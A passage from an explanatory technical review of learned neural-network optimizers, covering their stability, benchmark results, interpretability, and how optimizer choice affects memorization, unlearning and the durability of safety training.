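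Huang and colleagues extend that range by restarting meta-training from saved late states. Increasing the probability of a restart from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the latest step that meta-training reached from about 5,000 to 91,000. They also trained a vision transformer for 50,000 steps on ImageNet, a standard image collection. It reached 32.1% accuracy with a simple learned optimizer that had ordinary meta-training. With the same optimizer network meta-trained using restarts and imitation, it reached 75.2%, slightly above the 74.0% it reached with AdamW, the version of Adam with separate weight decay. The original failure therefore came from the meta-training rather than the network's architecture.

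VeLO also handles continuing a finished run badly, because the user fixes the run's length in advance. Metz and colleagues compared ways of continuing on 620 tasks. Letting the step count run past the planned end was the worst method in 52% of them. Resetting the optimizer's memory often made the loss spike and then only partly recover. The loss also spiked when VeLO took over a model that another optimizer had partly trained, as is common in fine-tuning. Every run in VeLO's meta-training had started from random weights.

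### Stability on a noisy quadratic

Harrison and colleagues analysed divergence in a setting simple enough for exact mathematics. The loss is a quadratic bowl whose minimum moves at random from step to step, as a stand-in for the noise from random batches:

ℓ(w) = ½ (w − ξ)ᵀ H (w − ξ)

Here ξ is the random position of the minimum and H is the matrix of curvatures. The optimizer multiplies the gradient by αI + P, where I is the identity matrix, α is a hand-chosen learning rate and P is a matrix that represents the learned part. Putting the gradient H(w − ξ) into the update gives

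wₜ₊₁ = A wₜ + (I − A) ξₜ, with A = I − (αI + P)H

For a single weight with curvature h, A is the number 1 − (α + p)h. Each step multiplies the weight's distance from the average minimum by A and then adds noise.

| Value of A | Result |
|---|---|
| Well inside the range −1 to 1 | The distance shrinks and the noise stays bounded |
| Slightly below 1 | Training barely moves, which looks like a plateau |
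| Above 1 | The weight moves uphill and the distance grows exponentially |
| Below −1 | The weight overshoots the minimum by more each time |

With many weights, the same test applies to the eigenvalues of A, the factors by which it stretches particular directions. Harrison and colleagues proved that no eigenvalue is larger than 1 in size if

−α ≤ λ_min(P) and λ_max(P) ≤ 2/λ_max(H) − α

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The theorem assumes that all the curvatures are positive and that P is diagonalizable with real eigenvalues.

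The first condition helps explain why an optimizer can pass meta-training and diverge later. Suppose A = 1.001 in one direction and the weight starts 0.0001 from its minimum. Without noise, the distance is only 0.0007 after 2,000 steps, so the growth would barely affect a meta-loss computed over those steps. The distance passes 1 at about step 9,200 and keeps growing. Adding a little ordinary gradient descent, with a positive α, can lower A to 0.999 and make the direction stable.

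The second condition depends on the new task's curvature, which the optimizer's designer does not control. If α + p = 0.1, a direction with curvature 10 gives A = 0, which is ideal. A direction with curvature 25 gives A = −1.5, and the distance grows by half at every step. Raising α also lowers the curvature at which the distance starts to grow.

Harrison and colleagues used the analysis to design an optimizer called STAR. It adds a hand-designed term based on Adam and momentum to the network's output, divides that output by a running estimate of gradient size, and keeps the network's parameters small through strong weight decay in meta-training. They meta-trained it on a single small image classifier for 2,000 steps, and it remained stable for almost a hundred times as many. They also showed four unfamiliar tasks, including a language model, on which the version without these changes diverged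 every time. STAR kept reducing the loss on all four, provided they chose the weight decay strength well.

The theorem's guarantee does not extend to STAR on real networks, where the curvature changes during training, the learned part is not a fixed matrix, and nobody knows the largest curvature in advance. Harrison and colleagues note that neural network training tends to reach the upper limit in practice.

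### Other architectures, other data and noisier gradients

The 2016 optimizer's failure on ReLU networks was an early sign that a change of architecture can make a learned optimizer fail. *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017) cites it as a negative result. Gradient scale may be part of the reason. A sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, while a ReLU's slope is 1 for any positive input, so the gradients passed back through the layers can be quite different in size.

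VeLO's meta-training included many architectures but no reinforcement learning. Metz and colleagues used VeLO to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. With PPO, a standard algorithm, the robot walked but earned a much lower reward than it did with Adam at its default settings. With evolution strategies, the robot only stood still.

The gradients in reinforcement learning are very noisy, but the data also change as the system's behaviour changes, so these results don't isolate the effect of noise. Varying the batch size isolates it better, since larger batches give less noisy gradients. On the language model with 100 million weights, VeLO with weight decay beat a tuned Adafactor at small batch sizes and fell behind at very large ones. Gradients with too little noise may therefore be as unlike those VeLO was trained on as gradients with too much, although a larger batch also means fewer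 steps for the same amount of data.

Moudgil and colleagues found that Celo2 performed about as well as a well-tuned AdamW at reinforcement learning on three Atari games, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores. They tuned Celo2's learning rate for each game, and the highest rate made training unstable on the one game for which they published details.

### VeLO on a standard benchmark

VeLO was the largest attempt to solve these problems by meta-training on a wide variety of tasks, and it used 4,000 TPU-months of compute. Its designers acknowledged limits with models above 500 million weights, runs above 200,000 steps, continued training and reinforcement learning. Within those limits, a single VeLO run matched or beat the best of 20 Adam trials on five of six tasks from the MLCommons benchmark. The exception was training a graph network, a model for data in the form of linked points.

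*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, an independent test by Fady Rezk and colleagues, compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings on four of the benchmark's tasks. Each task had a target score and a time limit. Adam reached the training target on all four tasks. VeLO reached it only on the graph network task, where it took 13,215 seconds and Adam took 9,277.

The "critical setting" in that test was the planned number of steps. When Rezk and colleagues reduced this number to 75% of its earlier value, VeLO reached the target it had previously missed on an advertising task, but missed the target on the graph network. A user who wants the better result has to try both settings, much as one tries several learning rates.

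VeLO did much better on validation data, which the model does not see in training. It reached three of the four validation targets, while Adam reached one and no other hand-designed optimizer reached more than two. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the others were overfitting, so VeLO may have benefited from reducing the training loss less. This is an advantage for users who care about new data, but VeLO's meta-training did not aim for it.

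### Celo2 at large scale

µLO and Celo2 take a different approach from VeLO's. Their designers built in scaling rules, so that a new task differs less from the old ones in the quantities the small network handles. By Moudgil and colleagues' account, the cheaper optimizer from *Celo* had lost some performance relative to VeLO.

Celo2 was meta-trained for only 4.5 GPU-hours on tiny images, but it was stable on language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion weights, and it beat both VeLO and a tuned AdamW. Moudgil and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in meta-training. Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, even though VeLO's meta-training had included vision transformers and ImageNet images.

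The baselines were well tuned. For AdamW, Moudgil and colleagues started from settings that earlier researchers had found with larger searches, which covered 13 learning rates for the smallest language model, and then tuned the weight decay further. For Celo2, they tried seven learning rates and three values of weight decay.

The best learning rate for Celo2 fell from 0.000464 on the smallest language model to 0.00002 on the largest, a factor of 23. AdamW's best rate fell by a factor of about 100, so this weakness is not specific to learned optimizers. But it does qualify the claim that Celo2 generalizes, because a person still had to search for the step size when the learned rule was transferred to a far larger model.

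Huang and colleagues' tests support the claim of stability but show a smaller advantage. When every method was tuned, the original Celo2 reached 75.9% on a vision transformer, against 74.0% for AdamW. On ResNet-50, an older type of image network, both reached about 75.8%. They also observed that their own learned optimizers, which include an improved Celo2, generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

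### The comparison on twelve small tasks

Choi and colleagues' October 2026 comparison seems to conflict with the results of Moudgil and colleagues' language tests, though its setup was very different. Without tuning for each task, Celo2 averaged 6% worse than Adam at a fixed learning rate of 0.001, while VeLO averaged 4.5% better and µLO 0.4% better.

| | Moudgil and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
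|---|---|---|
| Weights in the target models | 30 million to 1.3 billion | 32,000 to 6.85 million |
| Celo2's learning rate | Best of seven for each model | 0.000464 for language, 0.001 for the rest |
| Celo2's schedule | Warmup, then decay to zero | The same for language, constant for the rest |
| Adam baseline | AdamW, tuned, with a schedule | Adam, fixed, with no schedule |

Two tasks account for Celo2's deficit. On a small vision transformer, its accuracy was 15.9%, compared with 25.4% for Adam, and on a small BERT language model, its loss was 5.16, compared with 3.78 for Adam. On the other ten tasks, Celo2 averaged slightly above Adam. It beat Adam on six of the nine graph tasks.

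The learning rate could explain much of the vision result. Choi and colleagues used 0.001, the top of the range that Moudgil and colleagues searched, where Celo2 tended to do worse or become unstable. Moudgil and colleagues' own vision transformer did best at 0.000046, about 22 times lower, although that model was much larger. The task is also sensitive to tuning, since a better learning rate raised Adam's accuracy from 25.4% to 32.4%. Measuring how much of the gap comes from the learning rate would require rerunning Celo2 at several rates.

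The language results provide little evidence about Celo2's learned rule, because AdamW updates the embeddings, which make up about 94% of the small GPT model's 6.85 million weights (50,257 tokens with 128 numbers each). The model's score therefore depends heavily on how well the settings suited AdamW.

Most of VeLO's lead comes from the same vision transformer, where VeLO reached 35.2%. Against Adam with a tuned learning rate, the average lead over the twelve tasks shrinks to about 1.5%. VeLO was also meta-trained most densely on small models and moderate run lengths. The two studies are compatible if VeLO is the better choice for a single run of a small model, and Celo2 is better for a large model when it is practical to try several learning rates.

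Choi and colleagues tested their own optimizer far outside its meta-training, which used runs of 160 steps on models with at most 8,450 weights. When it updated all the weights for 250,000 steps, it beat Adam on the small BERT (a loss of 3.54 against 3.74) and nearly matched it on the small GPT (4.199 against 4.185). On a BERT with 109.5 million weights, it tied with Adam at 7.41. That tie is weak evidence that the optimizer generalizes to large models, because neither optimizer seems to have trained the large BERT properly. The small BERT, with 4% as many weights, reached a loss below 3.5 in the same configuration.

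Restricting every update to a weighted sum of past gradients is not enough to prevent divergence. In another experiment, with the overall scale fixed at 1, the learned weighting completed all three runs on the vision transformer, while equal weights for all the stored averages led to divergence in all three. The stability in this case came from the learned weighting.

### Whether broad meta-training is enough

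The case for relying on broad meta-training is that failures have become rarer and easier to avoid. The 2016 optimizer failed when the network's activation function changed. Ten years later, an optimizer meta-trained for a few hours on tiny images can train a language model with over a billion weights. Hand-designed optimizers also fail when the learning rate is wrong, and engineers trust Adam mainly because of its record. If a learned optimizer builds up a similar record, it seems arbitrary to demand more of it than of Adam.

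Success on tested tasks is a reasonable argument for using a learned optimizer, but it doesn't guarantee anything about an untested task. For any finite set of tests, someone could write an update rule that behaves exactly like Celo2 on all of them and produces useless updates on the next task. Statistical bounds avoid this problem only by assuming the new task comes from the same distribution as the tested ones, but the tasks people most want to use these optimizers for are often larger than any in the sample.

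The published failures did not need such a contrived rule. They matter even if nobody would write one and a network with two layers of eight units is unlikely to change its behaviour so abruptly. VeLO beat tuned Adam on all 83 tasks of its designers' own benchmark but was unstable on a language model with 8 billion weights. On the crystal task, it was far ahead in a run of 150,000 steps but behind in a run of 200,000.

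Small tests can even favour a design that does worse on the intended task. Huang and colleagues first compared restart probabilities on a small image task, where the lowest value, 0.1, gave the best loss. On a language model with 124 million weights, higher values did better, and the researchers settled on 0.8.

How much this matters in practice depends on the type of failure. Divergence wastes computation, but it is obvious, and a guard can stop the run or restore an earlier state. A mediocre result is easier to miss. Celo2's 15.9% on the vision transformer is recognizable as a failure only because Choi and colleagues had trained the same model with other optimizers. A user who ran Celo2 alone could easily have blamed the model or the data.

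## What can be read inside a learned optimizer

Engineers might foresee such failures if they could read an optimizer's rule and work out what it would do on a new task. The common complaint that learned optimizers are black boxes combines three separate problems. The rule may have no short description, there may be no way to predict what it will do on a new task, and there may be no explanation of why it made a particular update.

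Celo2's network lacks all three. Its few hundred trained numbers would fit on one page, and anyone can retrace the arithmetic behind any update. But a reader could not tell from those numbers whether, say, the rule takes smaller steps when gradients are noisy.

Adam has a short description that also explains each update. Suppose a weight's average gradient is 0.02 and the square root of its average squared gradient is 0.1. Adam lowers the weight by 0.2η, where η is the learning rate. This is a fifth of its usual full step, because the recent gradients have mostly cancelled out. Why they were slightly positive on average depends on the model and its data, and is just as hard to explain with any other optimizer.

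Adam's formula is much less useful for predicting how training will go. Engineers still have to find the best learning rate by trial when they move to a larger model, and otherwise they rely on how well Adam has worked in the past.

### Reverse engineering trained optimizers

The most detailed attempt to recover a description from trained optimizers comes from Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*. They trained a separate recurrent network for each of four tasks, with the gradient as its only input, and analysed it as a dynamical system, a state that changes from step to step by a fixed rule:

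hₖ₊₁ = F(hₖ, gₖ)
wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + r · hₖ₊₁

Here F is the trained network, h is its memory for one weight, and r is a list of trained numbers that converts the memory into a weight change. Ordinary momentum has the same form, except that h is a single number and F is a weighted sum.

One way to study a learned optimizer is to freeze its memory in a particular state and plot the weight change as a function of the gradient. For gradient descent, this plot is a straight line whose steepness is the learning rate. Clipping flattens the ends of the line, momentum shifts it up or down, and RMSProp makes it steeper or shallower. Researchers can compare the learned optimizer's plot with these by eye.

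The other tool looks for fixed points, which are states that F leaves unchanged as long as the gradient stays constant. Near a fixed point, a linear approximation of F works well, and it splits into independent parts of the form

vₖ₊₁ = βvₖ + αg + constant

This is momentum with decay factor β and learning rate α, so the researchers could calculate a network's momentum settings even though nobody had programmed them. With β = 0.9, for example, a gradient's influence falls to about 35% of its initial value after ten steps. In one optimizer trained on linear regression, the calculated values matched the best settings for ordinary momentum, and running the momentum part alone reproduced the whole network's behaviour almost exactly.

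| Mechanism | How it appears in the network | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Past gradients shift the plotted line | All four |
| Clipping | The line flattens for large gradients | Strong on a curved-valley test function, hardly used on linear regression |
| Learning rate schedule | The line's slope changes over time even when the gradient is zero | Linear regression and digit images |
| Step-size adaptation | Repeated large gradients make the line shallower | All four, but by a different route on digit images |

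Some of the behaviour was new. Step-size adaptation had an effect like RMSProp's but worked through fixed points that moved with the gradient. On digit images, once the gradient passed a certain size, larger gradients produced smaller steps. This happened with several random seeds, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues could not find a reason for it.

The tasks were tiny, with two parameters in the test function and 82,250 in the digit classifier, the largest target model. Celo2 has trained a model about 16,000 times larger than the classifier. The linear approximation also holds only near the fixed points, and an unfamiliar task could push the memory away from them. The study therefore partly describes each optimizer and gives some account of its updates, but provides very little basis for prediction. Its authors hoped their tools would help explain when learned optimizers generalize, and acknowledged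 that they had no overall picture of how the mechanisms fit together.

No comparable study of VeLO, µLO or Celo2 seems to have appeared since 2024. Celo2's memory should be easier to analyse because it consists of hand-written averages with known decay constants. But Celo2's orthogonalization step mixes the raw changes for a whole matrix, so a plot for a single weight would not show the final change to that weight.

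*Adaptive Learning Guided by Bias-Noise-Alignment Diagnostics* (Samanta and Williamson, 2025) still lists poor interpretability as a weakness of learned optimizers. It proposes giving the network inputs with plain meanings: whether the loss is drifting, how erratically it changes, and how closely the gradient agrees with past gradients. People can then understand the inputs, but not what the network does with them. Two of the three inputs come from the loss, so in private training they would need the same protection as VeLO's loss inputs.

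### Rules that start out as formulas

Another approach is to search for a formula instead of training a network. Lion is the best-known result. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes how a program search, followed by simplification, produced this rule:

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)
m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here m is a running average of gradients and λ is the strength of weight decay. The sign function keeps only the direction, so apart from weight decay every weight moves by exactly η.

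A formula can reveal a problem that short tests miss. Finkelstein and Brum (2026), in *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, evolved rules for very small networks and beat the best tuned standard optimizer in 25 of 30 experiments. Each run lasted only ten epochs (passes through the data). The winning rules had no single common form, but one pattern appeared in three experiments:

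new weight = c₁t(c₂μ + c₃)^c₄

where t is the step number, μ is an average of past gradients and the c's are constants. As printed, the old weight is missing from the formula. If training settled down and μ approached zero, the weight would keep growing in proportion to t, unless c₁ or c₃ were zero. Ten epochs are too few to expose this, but a reader can see it in the formula.

Language-model agents can also propose rules. In *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), they wrote optimizers in a restricted programming language. A compiler rejects programs whose parts do not fit together, such as one whose update has a different shape from the weight matrix. The best result, RS-MR, is a seven-line variant of Muon that shrinks the update for any block of weights where that update conflicts with the current gradient.

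Reading RS-MR also raises doubts about one line, which Li and colleagues describe as preventing excessively large updates. The line divides the update by 1 + 0.3σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function and x is never negative. This means σ(x) lies between 0.5 and 1, so the divisor can vary only between 1.15 and 1.3, which is too little to restrain a very large update. RS-MR did beat Muon on a language model with 1.1 billion weights, but the researchers leave the theoretical reason to future work, so it is still unclear why the rule works even though every line is readable.

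### Distilling a network into a formula

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, tried to combine the two approaches. They trained a learned optimizer as usual, recorded its inputs and outputs, and then searched for a formula that reproduced them. One result was

change = 0.013 · e^(−0.835 asinh(t)) · (erfc(sinh(gₜ) + Σ cᵢ tanh(gₜ₋ᵢ)) − 1)

The exponential makes the steps smaller as training goes on. The sum over the last 20 gradients acts as momentum. The expression in the outer brackets always lies between −1 and 1, so a huge gradient can't cause a huge step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same mechanisms by a different method.

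However, the formulas are only approximations. Zheng and colleagues report an R² of 0.88 for their best optimizer, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the typical error is about a third as large as the normal variation in the network's output. When they tested the method on Adam, whose formula is known, the R² was only 0.89 and the resulting formula included terms that Adam does not contain.

A proof about such a formula would apply to training runs that use the formula in place of the network it came from, but not to runs that use the network. Zheng and colleagues used the formula this way on larger models, after retuning its coefficients. On a small digit classifier, the formula usually performed slightly worse than the network. In the best case its loss was 0.09, against 0.08 for the network. For another optimizer, the formula's loss was 0.33, against 0.19.

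### Comparing the approaches

Goldie and colleagues compared these approaches in reinforcement learning and rated how interpretable each one is. The ratings are subjective, and the team meta-trained each algorithm with only one random seed.

| Method | Interpretability | Scalability |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, meta-trained directly | Bad | Best |
| Network distilled into another network | Bad | Good |
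| Network distilled into a formula | Medium | Bad |
| Rule proposed by a language model | Good | Medium |

The readable rules could do well when there were few inputs. For Learned Policy Optimisation, the language model's proposals did worst on the environments used in meta-training and best on new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO, the hand-written method the search started from. For a simple learned optimizer with eight inputs, the language model's rules were best everywhere, although they had the advantage of a learning rate tuned for each environment.

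The OPEN optimizer has many inputs, and both readable approaches failed badly on its version without memory. The search for a formula settled on rules that were almost constant, and many proposals from the language model, OpenAI's o3-mini from early 2025, caused errors. Goldie and colleagues did not attempt distillation on the version with memory because it would have needed more than 380 variables. The language model did well on that version, but its best rule was very similar to Adam. Newer models may handle many inputs better.

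Goldie and colleagues rated the language model's rules highest for interpretability partly because the model outputs a plain-text explanation with each proposal. But an explanation of what a rule is meant to do is not evidence that it works for that reason. *CliffSearch* (2026) reports runs in which Claude evolved optimizer code with or without a written theory. With one set of prompts, code alone gave a slightly lower loss (1.766 against 1.778), and with another, code with a theory gave a much lower loss (2.87 against 3.76). Four runs are too few to show whether the theories helped.

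### A network that only weights past gradients

Choi and colleagues' optimizer falls between a formula and a black box. It divides the target model's weights into groups of up to 256, each with its own stored gradient averages. In meta-training there were six per group, covering 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. The update for a group is

change = −s · Σ aᵢSᵢ

where Sᵢ is a stored average, the weightings aᵢ are never negative and add up to 1, and the scale s lies between 0 and 2. The form is fixed, and the optimizer's network chooses only s and the aᵢ, from summary statistics of the gradients and weights.

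This gives a partial account of every update. An engineer could record that 60% of the weighting went to the latest gradient and 10% to the oldest average, but not why the network produced those values. The records would also be enormous, since a model with a billion weights has about four million groups.

Whatever the network does, the fixed form guarantees that an update is never longer than twice the longest stored average. This limit grows with the gradients, so gradients a thousand times larger would permit updates a thousand times larger. As with ordinary momentum, the update can also move a weight in the opposite direction to the one the latest gradient alone would give. If the latest gradient for a weight is 1, the older average is −3, and both get equal weighting with s = 1, the weight rises by 1, although the latest gradient alone would lower it.

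Equal weightings made the vision transformer diverge but had a milder effect on a small image classifier. In the classifier test, Choi and colleagues switched to equal weightings after five updates and let the network keep setting the scale. Training loss, summed over the first 200 updates, was 16% higher than with the learned weightings, which the network chooses in a way nobody can interpret.

### What readability adds to a guarantee

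A readable rule makes it easier to look for and check a proof, but the proof may be hard to find or may not exist. For example, the one-line rule w ← w − η · sign(g) doesn't converge on the loss w² with η = 0.1 and a starting weight of 0.05, because the weight alternates forever between 0.05 and −0.05. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) mentions that the sign function can cause convergence problems in Lion too, and that a later variant replaces it with a smoother function.

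Noise can even make the gradient's sign wrong on average. If a gradient is −1 nine times out of ten and 19 otherwise, its average is +1, but the average of its sign is −0.8. A rule that followed the sign would usually move the weight in the wrong direction. According to *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025), one earlier convergence proof requires the assumption that the two averages agree.

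Lion's formula was public in February 2023. Twenty-one months later, *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) presented what it calls the first convergence proof for the case without constraints on the weights. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) points out that it is not obvious why a broader family of rules, which includes Lion, would minimize anything, given only their equations. The loss can rise along the way, so the proof needs a different quantity that never increases, known as a Lyapunov function. *Toward a Systematic Understanding and Interactive Search of Lyapunov-Style Proofs in Optimization* (2026) describes software that can help find one, but the user has to supply the algorithm explicitly.

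Other properties are easy to prove from the formula. If a weight under Lion starts between −1/λ and 1/λ, and ηλ is at most 1, its size after the next step is at most

(1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ

so it never leaves that range. The argument uses only the fact that sign(c) lies between −1 and 1, so the limit passes the replacement test for any network whose output readable code keeps in that range.

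## How the optimizer changes what a model learns at equal loss

Even when an optimizer keeps every weight within a fixed range, as Lion does, training could produce many different models that fit the training data equally well but give different answers on new inputs. Which one it produces depends on the starting weights, the order of the data and the update rule. An update rule's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of these models rather than others. This bias matters for safety because two optimizers can both reduce the training loss to zero and still produce models that fail in different situations.

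### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and predicts ax₁ + bx₂. Its only training example has the input (2, 1) and the correct answer 5, so the loss is zero whenever

2a + b = 5

The loss ½(2a + b − 5)² has the gradient (2a + b − 5) · (2, 1), so the entry for a is always twice the entry for b. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves a twice as far as b at every step and ends at (2, 1). Adam cancels the scale of each weight's gradient, so it moves both weights equally and ends at (5/3, 5/3) if the learning rate shrinks enough for it to settle. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) analyses sign descent, a simplified form of Adam without running averages, which behaves the same way here.

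| Update rule | Final weights | Loss | Prediction for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Both weights move equally | (5/3, 5/3) | 0 | 0 |
| Only a moves | (2.5, 0) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Only b moves | (0, 5) | 0 | −5 |

A rule that multiplies the two gradient entries by different positive numbers can produce any prediction between −5 and 2.5. With small enough steps, the loss falls at every step, so a wrapper that checks only for small steps and a falling loss would accept all of these rules.

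Gunasekar (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, asked whether we can predict the solution an algorithm reaches from how it measures distance. We can in this example, where gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights and equal movement finds the one whose largest weight is smallest.

The bias also depends on how the model is parameterized, a caveat that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attaches to any statement about an optimizer's implicit bias. If a programmer stores b as 2c and trains a and c, gradient descent ends at a = c = 1.25, so b = 2.5. The prediction for (1, −1) then changes from 1 to −1.25, although the data, the update rule and the set of possible models are the same.

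### Tests on small networks

For real networks, researchers have to train the same model with several optimizers and compare the results. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the field has judged optimizers too much by their speed. In one test, they trained a small network on three digit-recognition tasks in sequence, each with the pixels rearranged differently. They compared plain gradient descent, AdamW and Shampoo, a hand-written optimizer that accounts for interactions between weights. In each of ten trials, all three started from the same weights. The network trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy at the end because it had forgotten less of the earlier tasks.

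In another test, the network learned the digits two at a time. With Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not remove the difference. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. In the first test, they stopped training according to test error, so the networks may not have had equal training losses.

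An engineer can also build in a bias on purpose. If the update rule multiplies each gradient by a power of the weight's current size, small weights barely move, and training relies on a few large ones. This makes training slower, but the engineer can then delete most of the small weights with little effect on accuracy.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, come closer to comparing optimizers at an equal fit. In one of their tasks, each input contains noisy versions of eleven signs, each +1 or −1, and the label is their product. Knowing only ten of the signs doesn't help predict the label, so a network can't succeed by learning part of the rule.

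| | Gradient descent with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 78.6% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| Test accuracy | 63.4% | 55.8% | 52.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, and an ideal predictor would reach 99.7%. The networks fitted the training data about equally well, but the one trained with momentum generalized better to new examples. The figures are averages of only three runs, and Muon did best at the lowest learning rate tried, so a lower one might have improved its result. The three optimizers performed almost equally well with eight signs or fewer, and all were close to guessing with thirteen or more.

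A second task tested how much models relied on a shortcut. The label was the majority vote of seventeen signals, but the input also contained a stronger cue that matched the label about 90% of the time in training and half the time in testing. When the cue was wrong, accuracy was 36% with momentum, 38% with Adam and 25% with Muon. On another task, with a less reliable cue, Muon was the most accurate of the three when the cue was wrong. Together, these results make it hard to call any of these optimizers generally more prone to shortcuts.

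### Memorization and safety training in language models

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained language models on a mix of ordinary text and text with its tokens shuffled. A model can reproduce the shuffled text only by memorizing it. Given 128 tokens of a shuffled sequence, the model trained with Muon produced the right next token 65.0% of the time, compared with 55.8% for AdamW and 32.9% for plain gradient descent. On ordinary text, gradient descent did best at 93.4%, followed by AdamW at 90.1% and Muon at 88.9%.

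The models' final training losses differed, at 1.14 for Muon, 1.44 for AdamW and 2.31 for gradient descent, so some of the extra memorization may just reflect a closer fit. But a closer fit doesn't easily explain why Muon did worse on ordinary text. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) also gives some theoretical support for an effect of the optimizer itself. In its simple model of factual recall, one step of Muon stores significantly more items than one step of gradient descent. This could help a model learn rare facts, but also memorize private details that appear only once.

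Optimizers can also affect how well a model's behaviour survives later changes. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with seven billion weights to forget either Harry Potter books or BBC news articles. They compared Adam with Sophia, which also uses information about curvature, and with 1-bit Adam, which keeps only the sign of each update. The results were similar until the researchers rounded the weights to four bits, a common way to save memory. The models trained with Adam and Sophia then recovered much more of the forgotten material than those trained with 1-bit Adam.

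Lang and colleagues also tried zeroth-order optimization, which works like the evolution strategies used in meta-training. It removed less of the material at first, but the removal held up best after both rounding and 100 steps of retraining on the forgotten text. It also seems to have reached a different kind of solution. Blending the weights of the Adam and 1-bit Adam models gave models that behaved much like both, but blending the Adam and zeroth-order models did not.

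Zeroth-order steps can also make safety training more durable. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests for 100 gradient steps. They then compared the effect of ten more gradient steps with that of ten zeroth-order steps. The model given zeroth-order steps complied with fewer harmful requests, averaged over three measures, after rounding and after noise was added to its weights or activations. This is probably because zeroth-order steps evaluate the loss at slightly altered weights, which favours refusals that survive small alterations.

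### The case that data and architecture matter more

*Aligned but Fragile* also contains evidence that the optimizer is a secondary influence. The original Llama model, with its weights rounded to four bits, complied with 21.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The 100 gradient steps of safety training reduced this to 9.0%, and zeroth-order steps reduced it further to 6.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on more safety examples with an ordinary optimizer.

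In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) measured how data and optimizer affect language models with 1.2 billion weights. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks after fine-tuning.

| | AdamW throughout | Muon throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 24 billion tokens of pretraining data | 15.8 | 18.8 |
| 193 billion tokens | 22.0 | 27.6 |

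Using eight times as much data helped more than changing the optimizer, but the optimizer's gain of 5.6 points still matters. Some of that gain comes from Muon's lower pretraining loss, so not all of it is a difference at equal loss. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the choice of optimizer made almost no difference. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, rose from 51.2% on a standard test to 77.8% with AdamW and 78.2% with Muon.

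Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied a more direct safety problem, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would prevent this spread. None gave a meaningfully safer model at an equal or lower training loss. The model's internal activations before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in safety scores across questions. These results suggest that the data and the original model shape the outcome more than the schedule does, but the experiment did not compare different update rules.

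Even the study of the eleven signs supports this view. On the hardest part of one task, all twenty optimizer configurations that Zhang and Liu tried scored between 49.9% and 50.5%. Freezing the weights attached to irrelevant inputs raised the accuracy of the three main optimizers to between 68% and 71%. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, nine configurations differed by about two percentage points on a given network. Switching to a larger network improved all nine by more than four points, although each result came from a single run.

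These results are a good reason to work on data and architecture first when trying to improve a model. They are much less useful for a guarantee, because models with similar average performance can still differ greatly on a particular kind of input. In one of Zhang and Liu's tasks, Muon was only about one point ahead of momentum overall, but it led by 12 points (67.6% against 55.6%) on a pattern that made up a tenth of the examples. That lead disappeared when the researchers froze the weights for the background inputs, so knowing the optimizer would not have been enough to predict it.

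### The implicit bias of learned optimizers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns hand-written optimizers. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test of a learned one in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*. They meta-trained an optimizer on about 6,000 tasks, then ran it on the loss ½(x − y)², which is zero along the line x = y. Adam went to the nearest point on that line. The learned optimizer also approached the line but moved toward (0, 0) as well, as though the loss included a penalty for large weights.

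The gradients for x and y are always equal and opposite here, so they contain no signal to shrink both weights. The movement toward zero probably came from another input to the network, such as the weights' own values. Meta-training could have encouraged it, because Metz and colleagues used validation loss as the meta-loss, and smaller weights often improve a model's performance on new data.

When an optimizer is meta-trained on training loss, as in the stability experiments by Harrison and colleagues, two final models with the same training loss count equally in the meta-loss, even if one does far worse on new data. Any tendency the optimizer has to reach one rather than the other is a side effect of learning to reduce the loss quickly, and nobody has selected it for being useful or safe.

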